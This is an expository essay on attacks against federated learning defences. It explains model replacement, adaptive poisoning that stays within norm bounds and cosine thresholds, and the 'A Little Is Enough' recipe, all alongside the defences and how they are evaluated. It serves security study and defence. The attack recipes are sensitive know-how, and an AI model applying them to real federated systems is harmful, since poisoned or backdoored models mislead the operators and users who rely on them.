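# Adaptive attacks on trust-scoring, clustering and norm-bounding defences in federated learning

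## How federated learning works and how a server checks updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with photo apps and phone keyboards as the motivating cases. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk prediction among the systems that use it. They distinguish "cross-device" deployments, where a tiny fraction of thousands to billions of clients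 takes part in each round, from "cross-silo" ones, where up to about a hundred organisations all take part in every round.

The server never sees a client's training data. This protects the data but also creates a security problem, because the server cannot redo the training to check whether the client was honest. It has to judge each client from the list of numbers the client sends.

### One training round

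A round starts when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, a vector of parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends the server the difference, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. This difference is the client's update. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples, and adds the result to the model:

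$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. When $\eta = 1$, the formula amounts to averaging the clients' local models, which is how McMahan and colleagues wrote it. They called the rule federated averaging, or FedAvg.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, currently (1, 2). Clients A and B hold 100 examples each and client C holds 200, so their weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. A sends the update (0.2, 0.1), B sends (0.1, 0.3) and C sends (0.3, 0.2). The server adds the weighted average, (0.225, 0.2), to the current model to get (1.225, 2.2).

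Suppose an attacker controls A and wants to move the model to (0, 1), a step of (−1, −1). Whatever A does, B and C add (0.175, 0.175) to the average. To cancel that and still make the step, A sends 4 × (−1.175, −1.175) = (−4.7, −4.7). The model lands on (0, 1), even though the honest clients hold three quarters of the data. An attacker who cannot see the other updates can send (−4, −4) and move the model to (0.175, 1.175), which is probably close enough.

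Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) named this trick model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. In the notation of *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), an attacker who wants the model $w^*$ sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$, where the boost factor $\beta = n/(\eta n_k)$ cancels the client's small weight in the average. The trick works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and hardly change the result. Choosing different weights from FedAvg's would not remove the weakness, because *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one malicious client. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant who may send anything.) Weighting by dataset size creates another weakness, because clients report their own sizes and can lie. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues,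 2021) gives every client equal weight for that reason.

### What attackers want, and how to measure it

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model less accurate on all kinds of inputs. After a backdoor attack, the model works normally unless an input carries a trigger, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels stamped on an image or something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Sun and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect, because an untargeted attack visibly lowers accuracy on the main task, while the server usually doesn't know which trigger to test for.

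There are also two ways to produce a malicious update. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the client's training examples, for instance by swapping labels, then trains as the protocol prescribes and sends the resulting update. In model poisoning, the attacker crafts the update directly or changes the training procedure, and can send any vector. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) point out in *FLTrust* that model poisoning includes data poisoning, since an attacker can always compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send it.

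Attackers who can craft their updates directly need far fewer malicious clients than those who can only poison training data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy with crafted updates, compared with 400 using poisoned data. They also report that a single attacker, selected in one round, could raise backdoor accuracy to 100%. Sun and colleagues found a weaker effect on a handwriting task where honest clients held correctly labelled versions of the targeted digits. The backdoor weakened once the share of malicious clients fell below 1%.

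Two numbers measure the damage from an attack. Test error is the fraction of ordinary test examples that the model labels wrongly. Attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Cao and colleagues leave out triggered inputs whose true label is already the attacker's choice, since these would count as successes even when the model labels them correctly.

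It takes both numbers to judge a defence. Cao and colleagues ran plain averaging on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack the test error was 0.04. One untargeted attack raised it to 0.28. A backdoor attack with scaled-up updates *lowered* it to 0.02, while the attack success rate was 1.00. Anyone watching test error alone would have concluded that the attackers were helping. (In a sense they were: Cao and colleagues suspect that the attackers' additional training examples made the model generalise better.)

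### Length and direction

Most checks on updates rest on two measurements. The length of an update, or its L2 norm, is

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_d v_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. Here is how some two-parameter updates compare with (3, 4):

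| Update | Length | Cosine with (3, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 |

A server has to check both cosine and length to distinguish the honest update (3, 4) from (6, 8), which has the same direction, and from (−3, −4), which has the same length but would cancel it completely. In the three-client example, either check would expose the attacker's update (−4.7, −4.7), which has length 6.6, while the honest updates have lengths between 0.22 and 0.36.

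### Three kinds of check

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defences and sorted them by whether the server reweights an update, modifies it or filters it out. Each type has a common form based on length or cosine similarity.

**Agreement with a reference update.** The server can compute an update of its own and see who agrees with it. It keeps a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and trains on it each round just as a client would, which yields a reference update $\Delta_0$. A client's trust score is its cosine with the reference, with negative values set to zero:

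$$TS_k = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0))$$

FLTrust uses this score, and also rescales every update to the reference's length before taking the weighted average. In the example, any reference near (0.2, 0.2) would give the attacker's update a weight of zero. The root dataset can be as small as the 100 examples Cao and colleagues used, and they mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. The check requires honest clients' updates to point roughly the same way as the reference. FLTrust's security proof makes this a formal condition by assuming that the client data and root data all come from one distribution. In experiments, however, the method still worked when the root data differed moderately from the clients' data overall.

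**A norm bound.** This check needs no data. The server chooses a greatest permitted length $M$ and shrinks anything longer, without changing its direction:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1, \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

With $M = 0.5$, the honest updates in the example are unchanged and the attacker's shrinks to about (−0.35, −0.35). The model then moves by (0.087, 0.087), which is in the right direction but less than half as far as it would move if A were honest. A norm bound is useful only if honest updates are short enough for $M$ to be set just above them. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Against an attacker who knew the bound, $M = 3$ prevented the backdoor with almost no harm to the main task, but $M = 5$ on its own did not, so there is little room for error. The right value also falls during training, since Nguyen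 and colleagues found that honest updates get shorter as training goes on. A bound that fits the early rounds will therefore be too loose later.

**Grouping and removal of outliers.** The server can also compare the updates with one another and drop those that stand apart. A simple recent version comes from Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. The server scales all updates to the same length, averages them into $\bar\Delta$, and keeps the set $S$ of clients whose cosine with that average reaches a threshold $\tau$:

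$$S = \{\,k : \cos(\Delta_k, \bar\Delta) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Only the updates in $S$ go into the new model. Clustering filters such as FLAME instead compare every pair of clients and keep one group that contains more than half of them. Both kinds of filter need honest clients to be in the majority and their updates to resemble one another more than they resemble the malicious ones. If the attackers formed the larger and tighter group, the filter would throw out the honest clients.

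All three checks assume the server can see individual updates. Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the server then cannot look for anomalies. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could still prove cryptographically that their updates respect a norm bound, but in 2019 they considered doing this efficiently an open problem.

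### Why honest updates differ

Honest updates differ because clients hold different data, and this makes the checks harder. A phone holds one person's messages and a hospital holds scans from one region. McMahan and colleagues treated such data, which are not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), as a defining property of federated learning from the start. If the data were IID, as if all the examples had been shuffled and dealt out at random, each client's loss would on average equal the loss over everyone's data. Each honest update would then be a noisy copy of the same vector, and the checks would be fairly easy to run.

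Non-IID data makes honest updates spread out, so the server has to widen its limits to keep accepting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest updates have a cosine with their average of at least 0.95 when data are IID and at least 0.3 when they are not. To keep all its honest clients, the server must then lower $\tau$ to 0.3. An update of length 1 with cosine 0.95 has a sideways component, at right angles to the average, of $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$, while at cosine 0.3 this component is 0.95. With the lower threshold, an attacker can therefore push the model about three times as far sideways with an update of the same length that the server still accepts.

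The server could keep its limits tight and accept the loss of some honest clients, but this can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, all honest, on data where some digits were much rarer than others. They compared averaging with three robust rules: Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours; the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter; and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. On IID data, all three stayed within about one percentage point of averaging's 98.8% accuracy. On non-IID data, averaging still scored 98.75%, while Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The models trained with these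 three rules had learned the two or three most common digits and little about the rest.

*SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that honest updates may form several separate clusters, and that a rule like Krum may switch between clusters or select a malicious update that lies in the middle.

Some of the difficulty is there in principle. When a strange update arrives, the client may be malicious or may just have rare data, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) identifies this confusion as the thing that makes the non-IID case so much harder. Karimireddy and colleagues turned it into a theorem. For any training algorithm there are sets of clients on which the squared gradient at the final model, a measure of how far training stopped from an optimum, stays at least of order

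$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share and $\zeta^2$ is the variance of the honest clients' gradients around their mean. More rounds of training do not help. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and Karimireddy and colleagues also show a way out: if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest gradients all shrink to zero near the optimum, their disagreement disappears with them, and for a small enough malicious share training can converge after all.

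*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, lists conditions that decide whether robust aggregation works, including the concentration of honest updates, the malicious share, the number of parameters and non-IID data. Yet about half of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues examined used IID data, which is the easy case.

### Adaptive attacks, and what passing a check means

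An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence it must pass. The update (−4.7, −4.7) is not adaptive, and a norm bound of 0.5 removes most of its effect. An attacker who knew the bound would look for the most harmful update of length 0.5 or less. Sun and colleagues tested their norm bound against such an attacker, who trains the backdoor while keeping the boosted update's length at most $M$. But Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the 50 papers they examined used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.

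Such a search can succeed because a check measures very little of an update. In two dimensions, an update's length and its cosine with a fixed reference leave at most two possible vectors. One of the digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, so the same two measurements leave 1,663,368 dimensions in which the update can vary, and a backdoor may well fit in them.

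*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes an attacker who simulates the updates that other clients are likely to send and chooses a change that those updates will probably not overwrite. This lets the attacker plant a backdoor despite a tight norm bound, even with few chances to contribute. The paper still recommends norm bounds, because without one an attacker can use cruder model replacement. It also reports that Krum or median aggregation stops this attack.

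An update can even be perfectly honest in content and do harm. In the "mimic" attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, the malicious clients all copy the update of one honest client, round after round. No check that takes updates one at a time can reject the copies without rejecting the original. (A server could search for exact duplicates, though a little noise on each copy would presumably defeat that.) The attacker does need to see an honest client's update, which is a strong assumption. The copies give one client's data far too much influence, and with 5 malicious clients out of 25 the digit classifier's accuracy came out as follows:

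| Aggregation rule | IID data | Non-IID data | Non-IID data, with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

On non-IID data, every robust rule did worse than no defence, Krum by 55 percentage points. The last column shows bucketing, a countermeasure in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in pairs and applies its rule to the pair averages, which resemble one another more than single updates do. But one malicious update spoils a whole pair, so the malicious share can double. Centred clipping, which is related to the norm bound but limits each update's distance from an estimate of the average, lost little even without bucketing.

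Nguyen and colleagues, who designed FLAME, argue that no server can be sure of detecting every backdoored model, because an attacker controls both the length and the direction of a malicious update. FLAME therefore filters out updates with a large angular deviation and uses a norm bound and added noise to deal with the rest.

Lesaignoux and colleagues try to hinder adaptive attacks by hiding which clients the filter rejected, so that attackers cannot find the threshold by trial and error. With their filter, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points across six published attacks and three datasets. All six attacks are older than the filter, so this result is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets the threshold.

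## Setting the attacker's powers and the measure of success

The same defence can pass one test and fail another because the testers gave the attacker different powers. A result means little until the reader knows how many clients the attacker controlled, how often the server picked them, whether they worked together and what they knew. Krauß, König and colleagues complain in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) that defence papers share no definition of an adaptive attacker, and that some never specify what their attacker can do.

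### What each side knows

Krauß and colleagues' attacker knows the server's code and the details of its defence. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues let the attacker know the exact norm bound, following the cryptographic principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. This is a sensible default, since the server's operator can't be sure that its thresholds haven't leaked.

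Some testers also let the attacker see the honest updates before sending anything. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Hammer and Anvil*, and one or two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break three standard defences. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider this power unrealistic, because a client that waits for all the others before computing its own update may miss the server's deadline. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacker has to estimate the honest updates by training on the compromised clients' clean data. Some of the 15 attacks whose requirements Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list in *SoK* don't need even an estimate. For example, a client can flip the signs of its own update without any outside knowledge. "Inner product manipulation", which sends the average honest update with its sign reversed,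 does require access to the honest updates.

An attacker facing a trust score would benefit most from having the root dataset, which is enough to compute the reference update almost exactly. Keeping the dataset secret probably helps less than one would hope, because an attacker can estimate the update by training on other clean data. The estimate will be good if the root data resemble the clients' data, which is also when trust scores work best.

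Testers can also favour the server by giving it information it may not have in practice. Trimmed mean, which drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, requires the number of malicious updates in the round. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, note that a server may find this number hard to estimate. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore test servers that are not given the share of attackers or their tactics, and they let attackers split into groups and change methods between rounds.

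Collusion usually helps the attacker, because malicious clients can pool their data to better estimate the honest updates and then send matching updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack without collusion, in which each malicious client uses only its own data and the models it receives from the server.

| Choice | Favours the attacker | Favours the defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
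| Malicious share | 20% or more | 0.01% |
| Sampling | The same number of malicious clients in every round | Random sampling from a huge population |
| Collusion | Clients share data and coordinate | Each client works alone |
| Defence and thresholds | Attacker knows both | Attacker knows neither |
| Honest updates | Attacker sees them first | Attacker estimates them or does without |
| Root dataset | Attacker has a copy | Attacker has only unrelated data |
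| Number of malicious updates | Server has to guess | Server knows |
| Score | Highest attack success rate in any round | Highest accuracy in any round |

### Phones and institutions

In a cross-device system, the server samples clients at random, so the attacker can't choose when to take part. Chen and colleagues give the example of a server that picks 10 of 100 clients per round. To be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients in a given round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100. Experiments that place four malicious clients in every round therefore assume an attacker who controls roughly that share of clients.

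Small samples can hurt the defender as well. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that the server may by chance sample a malicious majority, which breaks any filter that relies on an honest majority. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 10 clients, this happens in about six rounds out of 1,000. With 50 sampled clients, it practically never happens.

In a cross-silo system, every client takes part in every round, so sampling never keeps an attacker out. With 20 hospitals, the smallest possible malicious share is 5%. The threat depends on whether an attacker can take over even one member and stay inside its systems throughout training. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this unlikely, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and a member that cheated would risk prosecution. They consider poisoned data from the institutions'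 own customers more plausible, but in their simulations it had no effect, even on plain averaging. Mouri and colleagues agree that breaching several such networks is extremely difficult, but they ran most of their experiments in a cross-silo setting with 20% of the clients malicious.

### How large a malicious share is realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* is the best-known attack on the field's assumptions. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, observed that earlier papers on untargeted attacks let the attacker control 20% to 50% of clients. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a large botnet or build one, then avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do all that could make money more directly from bank fraud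 or ransomware. They set the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. (On a billion phones, 0.01% is still 100,000.)

At these shares they found little damage. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack, 85.1% under data poisoning and 82.9% under model poisoning. With a norm bound or another robust rule, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on all three of their datasets. They concluded that a norm bound, which needs almost no computation, protects production systems from untargeted attacks as well as the computationally heavier rules do.

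The result for robust rules looks fairly solid, since it mostly held even when 1% of clients were malicious. The result for plain averaging is weaker, because the score is the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. The attacker multiplies the malicious update by something like $10^{20}$, and one such update ruins the model. In the handwriting experiment, the server sampled 50 of 34,000 clients each round, so when 0.01% of clients are malicious, one is sampled in about one round in 200, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of training. A model that an attacker ruins in round 200 keeps its score from round 199. This measure is misleading unless the server tests every new model and can go back to an old one.

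The number of clients sampled per round also matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that production systems may sample up to 5,000, and at that size a malicious share of 0.01% would put at least one malicious client in 39% of rounds. Some of the paper's figures are also doubtful. For handwriting, its introduction gives a loss of 10 points under model poisoning at 0.01%, while its results section gives about 2. The CIFAR10 experiment has only 1,000 clients, too few for a 0.01% share to amount to one malicious client.

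The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among experts, and nobody has measured them. They also rest on the assumption that the service keeps out fake accounts. Mozaffari and colleagues, who include one of the authors of the 2021 paper, dropped that assumption. They suppose that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 runs the target app, so a compromised client with real data costs $100 and a fake one $1. Their hybrid attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and equips the fake clients with synthetic images. Against a norm bound on CIFAR10, with about 1,000 honest clients and a malicious share of 10%, the results were:

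| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

An attacker can cheaply control 10% of the clients in a small service with weak identity checks. Those prices don't apply to Gboard, where a 10% share would take about 111 million fake phones that could get past Google's checks.

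More recent papers still disagree about what share of clients an attacker can realistically control. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls 10% realistic, citing botnets and fake accounts, and tests it with 50 clients. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could infect phones on a large scale without any coordination afterwards. This addresses the objection about running a botnet, but reaching their 20% in a system of a million phones would still mean infecting 200,000. Chen and colleagues, who set out to correct unrealistic assumptions, settle on 1% to 10%, which is 100 to 1,000 times the 2021 limit for model poisoning. Papers also calculate the percentage differently. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) adds 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones and calls this 20%, whereas Mozaffari and colleagues,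 who divide by all clients, would call it 16.7%.

An attacker could plausibly control 10% or more of the clients in a small service that anyone can join, or in a group of ten institutions, where one malicious member is enough. Such shares remain implausible for the largest phone systems.

### Calculating the margin

A defence's margin is what it still saves under its strongest known adaptive attack, compared with plain averaging. Plain averaging is a natural baseline because most systems use it: of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 offer no defence against poisoning. Three numbers are needed:

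- $c$, the accuracy the defence costs when nobody attacks
- $d_{\text{def}}$, the accuracy the defended model loses under the strongest adaptive attack
- $d_{\text{avg}}$, the accuracy plain averaging loses under *its* strongest attack

The accuracy that the defence preserves is then

$$d_{\text{avg}} - d_{\text{def}} - c$$

Here is an invented case:

| | No attack | Strongest attack | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
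| Plain averaging | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| With the defence | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

The defence lowers accuracy by 4 points when there is no attack, but under attack it raises accuracy from 10% to 70%, a net gain of 60 points. Judged on average accuracy alone, the defence is worth using if attackers strike more than one training run in 16.

Each aggregation rule must be tested against the attack that harms it most. An attacker trying to evade a norm bound sends small updates, which may do little harm to plain averaging. Suppose that, under the strongest attack on each rule, accuracy is 70% with the norm bound and 10% with plain averaging, so the defence gains 60 points. If the attack designed for the norm bound lowered plain averaging only to 65%, using it to test both rules would show a gain of just 5 points.

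Many papers report only the loss relative to the same rule's clean accuracy, usually as "attack impact", which leaves out $c$. A server that ignored every update would have an attack impact of zero. The loss of accuracy from the defence itself can be large. On non-IID CIFAR10 with no attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% for both averaging and a norm bound, 86.2% for Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum's rule), 84.2% for the coordinate-wise median and 46.9% for Krum. Whether a defence is worth having then depends on the malicious share. If model poisoning at a realistic share takes averaging only to 82.9%, switching to the median gains at most 1.3 points under attack and loses 2.4 points when there is no attack.

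Mouri and colleagues tested defences on handwritten digits with 20% malicious clients. Averaging scored 95.0% without an attack and 9.8% under the worst of eight attacks, about what random guessing would give. FLTrust scored 95.5% and 87.2%, so it lost no accuracy without an attack and beat averaging by about 77 points under attack. FLAME scored 93.3% and 14.1%, so it lost 1.7 points without an attack and beat averaging by about 4 under attack. But none of the attacks was tailored to FLTrust or FLAME, and the data were IID. The 77 points are therefore an upper limit on FLTrust's margin in this setting, and an attacker who knew about the trust score might well reduce it.

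### A separate margin for backdoors

A backdoor can work perfectly without changing accuracy, so the calculation above would not detect it. Suppose that under a backdoor attack, plain averaging gives 89% accuracy and a 98% attack success rate, while the defended model has 85% accuracy and a 93% success rate. The defence has lowered the success rate by 5 points and accuracy by 4. That is a poor trade-off, even if the same defence preserves 60 points of accuracy under an untargeted attack.

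The backdoor margin is the attack success rate under averaging minus the rate under the defence, again with each facing its own strongest attack. Accuracy must be reported alongside it because, as Fenaux and colleagues point out, a server can remove any backdoor by replacing the model with random numbers. They count an attack as successful when its success rate exceeds 50%. This threshold makes defences easier to compare, but it would count a backdoor that works 49% of the time as a failure, even though few operators would accept one.

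The round in which testers measure success also matters, because a backdoor may come and go during training. Chen and colleagues average the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much it varies. They tested six backdoor attacks on plain averaging with random sampling, non-IID data, and clients of uneven speed and reliability. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others stayed weak at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one share, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which any operator would notice.

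The 2021 argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues about realistic shares of compromised clients may not apply to backdoors, because they tested only untargeted attacks. They state in their appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

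## Turning a check into a constraint: damage against detection

An attacker who knows the server's check can treat it as a constraint and look for the most harmful update that satisfies it. Suppose that $m$ of the $N$ clients in a round are malicious, that $A$ is the server's aggregation rule, and that a prime marks a crafted update. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\Delta'_1,\dots,\Delta'_m} \text{damage}\big(A(\Delta'_1,\dots,\Delta'_m,\Delta_{m+1},\dots,\Delta_N)\big) \quad \text{such that the server accepts the } \Delta'_i$$

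The damage might be the model's error on ordinary examples for an untargeted attack, or the attack success rate for a backdoor. The server would usually reject the most harmful update, so the attacker has to give up some damage to avoid detection, and a good check makes the attacker give up a lot. Published attacks differ mainly in how they measure damage and how they find the limit of what the server accepts.

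### Pushing the model backwards

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measured damage by how far the attack drags the model against the direction it would otherwise have taken. Let $g$ be the aggregate update without the attack and $g'$ the aggregate with it. Let $s$ list the signs of $g$'s entries: 1 for each parameter that would have risen and −1 for each that would have fallen. The attacker maximises

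$$s^\top (g - g')$$

If $g = (0.3, -0.1)$ and the attack turns it into $(0.1, 0.2)$, the first parameter ends up 0.2 too low and the second 0.3 too high, so the objective is 0.5. Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that rewarded deviation in any direction. It worked against Krum but did much worse against the trimmed mean and the median.

The solution depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attacker sends $-\gamma s$, a backward step of the same size $\gamma$ in every parameter. The attacker starts with $\gamma$ at a theoretical upper limit and halves it until Krum selects the crafted update in simulation. The other malicious clients send near-copies of this update. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. The 19 near-copies fill 19 of these places at almost no distance, so the crafted update has to be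 close to only 59 honest updates.

In this setting, the upper limit on $\gamma$ means the crafted update can be no longer than the longest honest update plus about 1.15 times the typical distance between the most central honest client and its neighbours. Non-IID data increases that distance, which allows the attacker a larger perturbation.

The attack shifts the trimmed mean even though the server discards every malicious value. If a parameter would have risen without the attack, all 20 malicious clients report values just below the lowest honest one. The server then drops the 20 lowest values, which are all malicious, and the 20 highest, which are all honest. It averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values, so the result is about 0.42 standard deviations below the mean of all 80 if the honest values follow a normal distribution.

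An attacker who can't see the honest updates estimates their mean and standard deviation from the compromised clients' own clean training, then reports values three to four standard deviations out. Fang and colleagues tested both versions with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on moderately non-IID data. On handwritten digits, a neural network's test error was:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
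| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Label flipping, a simple attack that many defence papers rely on, would have made Krum look perfectly safe, but under the optimised attack its error was 0.77. An attacker can reduce plain averaging to random guessing, which has an error of about 0.90 with ten digits, so Krum was only 13 points better. The trimmed mean's error was 0.23, which is 67 points better than guessing and a large margin for a defence that the attack supposedly broke. The margin was smaller on harder data. On images of colorectal tissue in eight classes, the trimmed mean's error rose from 0.17 to 0.69.

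Fang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server keeps a small validation set, measures how each client's contribution changes the model's loss, and removes the contributions that raise it most before aggregating. This worked against the attack designed for the trimmed mean but not against the one designed for Krum. A related defence, rejecting any client whose model has low accuracy, can exclude honest clients because their models vary in quality. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds on CIFAR10 with a model that was already 91% accurate, 28 honest participants out of 100 at least once sent a model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

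### How much room a cosine check leaves

The attacker's room is easy to calculate when the server checks cosine similarity. Suppose the server rescales all updates to length 1, the honest ones all point along a direction $\hat g$, and the server accepts any update whose cosine with $\hat g$ is at least $c$. An attacker who goes right to the limit can send

$$\Delta' = c\,\hat g + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v$$

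where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $\hat g$. If 20% of clients send this and the server takes a plain average, the model moves sideways by $0.2\sqrt{1-c^2}$ and forwards by $0.8 + 0.2c$:

| Lowest accepted cosine | Sideways part of the update | Sideways movement per round | Forward movement per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
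| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.9 still leaves the attacker 44% of the sideways push available at a threshold of 0. To cut the push to a tenth, the server would need a threshold of 0.995. The check limits backward movement much more. Without it, the malicious clients could send $-\hat g$ and reduce forward movement to 0.6, whereas with a threshold of 0.5 they can reduce it only to 0.9. A cosine check therefore constrains sideways attacks less than backward ones, and sideways movement is well suited to planting a backdoor.

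The movement adds up if the attacker keeps the same $v$. After ten rounds at $c = 0.9$, the model has moved 0.87 sideways, nearly as far as one full honest step. Honest clients tend to undo part of this drift if it makes the model worse on their own data, as an untargeted attack must. They are less likely to correct a backdoor whose trigger never appears in their data.

Real honest updates don't all point along $\hat g$, which makes things worse for the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that participants' updates were almost at right angles to one another. If 80 honest updates of length 1 are exactly at right angles, each has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.11$ with their average, so a threshold above 0.11 would reject every honest client. At 0.11 the crafted update can be almost entirely sideways. The honest updates also largely cancel in the average, while the 20 malicious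 ones all push the same way. The model then moves 0.20 sideways and only 0.11 forwards. (Twenty clients that agree this closely would stand out in another way, and FoolsGold, for one, looks for groups of clients that are too similar.)

### Hiding inside the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned the variation among honest clients into a recipe. They assumed that the honest values of parameter $j$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which the attacker estimates from the compromised clients. Every malicious client then sends

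$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

for every parameter, with $z$ as large as the defence will tolerate. To control the median of 50 values with 24 malicious clients, the attacker needs two honest clients to lie even further out, because 24 + 2 = 26 is a majority. Baruch and colleagues look up the point beyond which 2 in 50 values of a normal distribution lie, which gives $z = 1.75$.

That figure seems to overstate how far the attacker can go. Only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, so on average about one of them, rather than two, lies beyond 1.75. Setting the threshold so that 2 of the 26 lie beyond it on average gives $z = 1.43$. The correction matters more when the malicious share is small. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, the original formula gives $z = 0.47$ and the corrected one gives $z = 0.25$.

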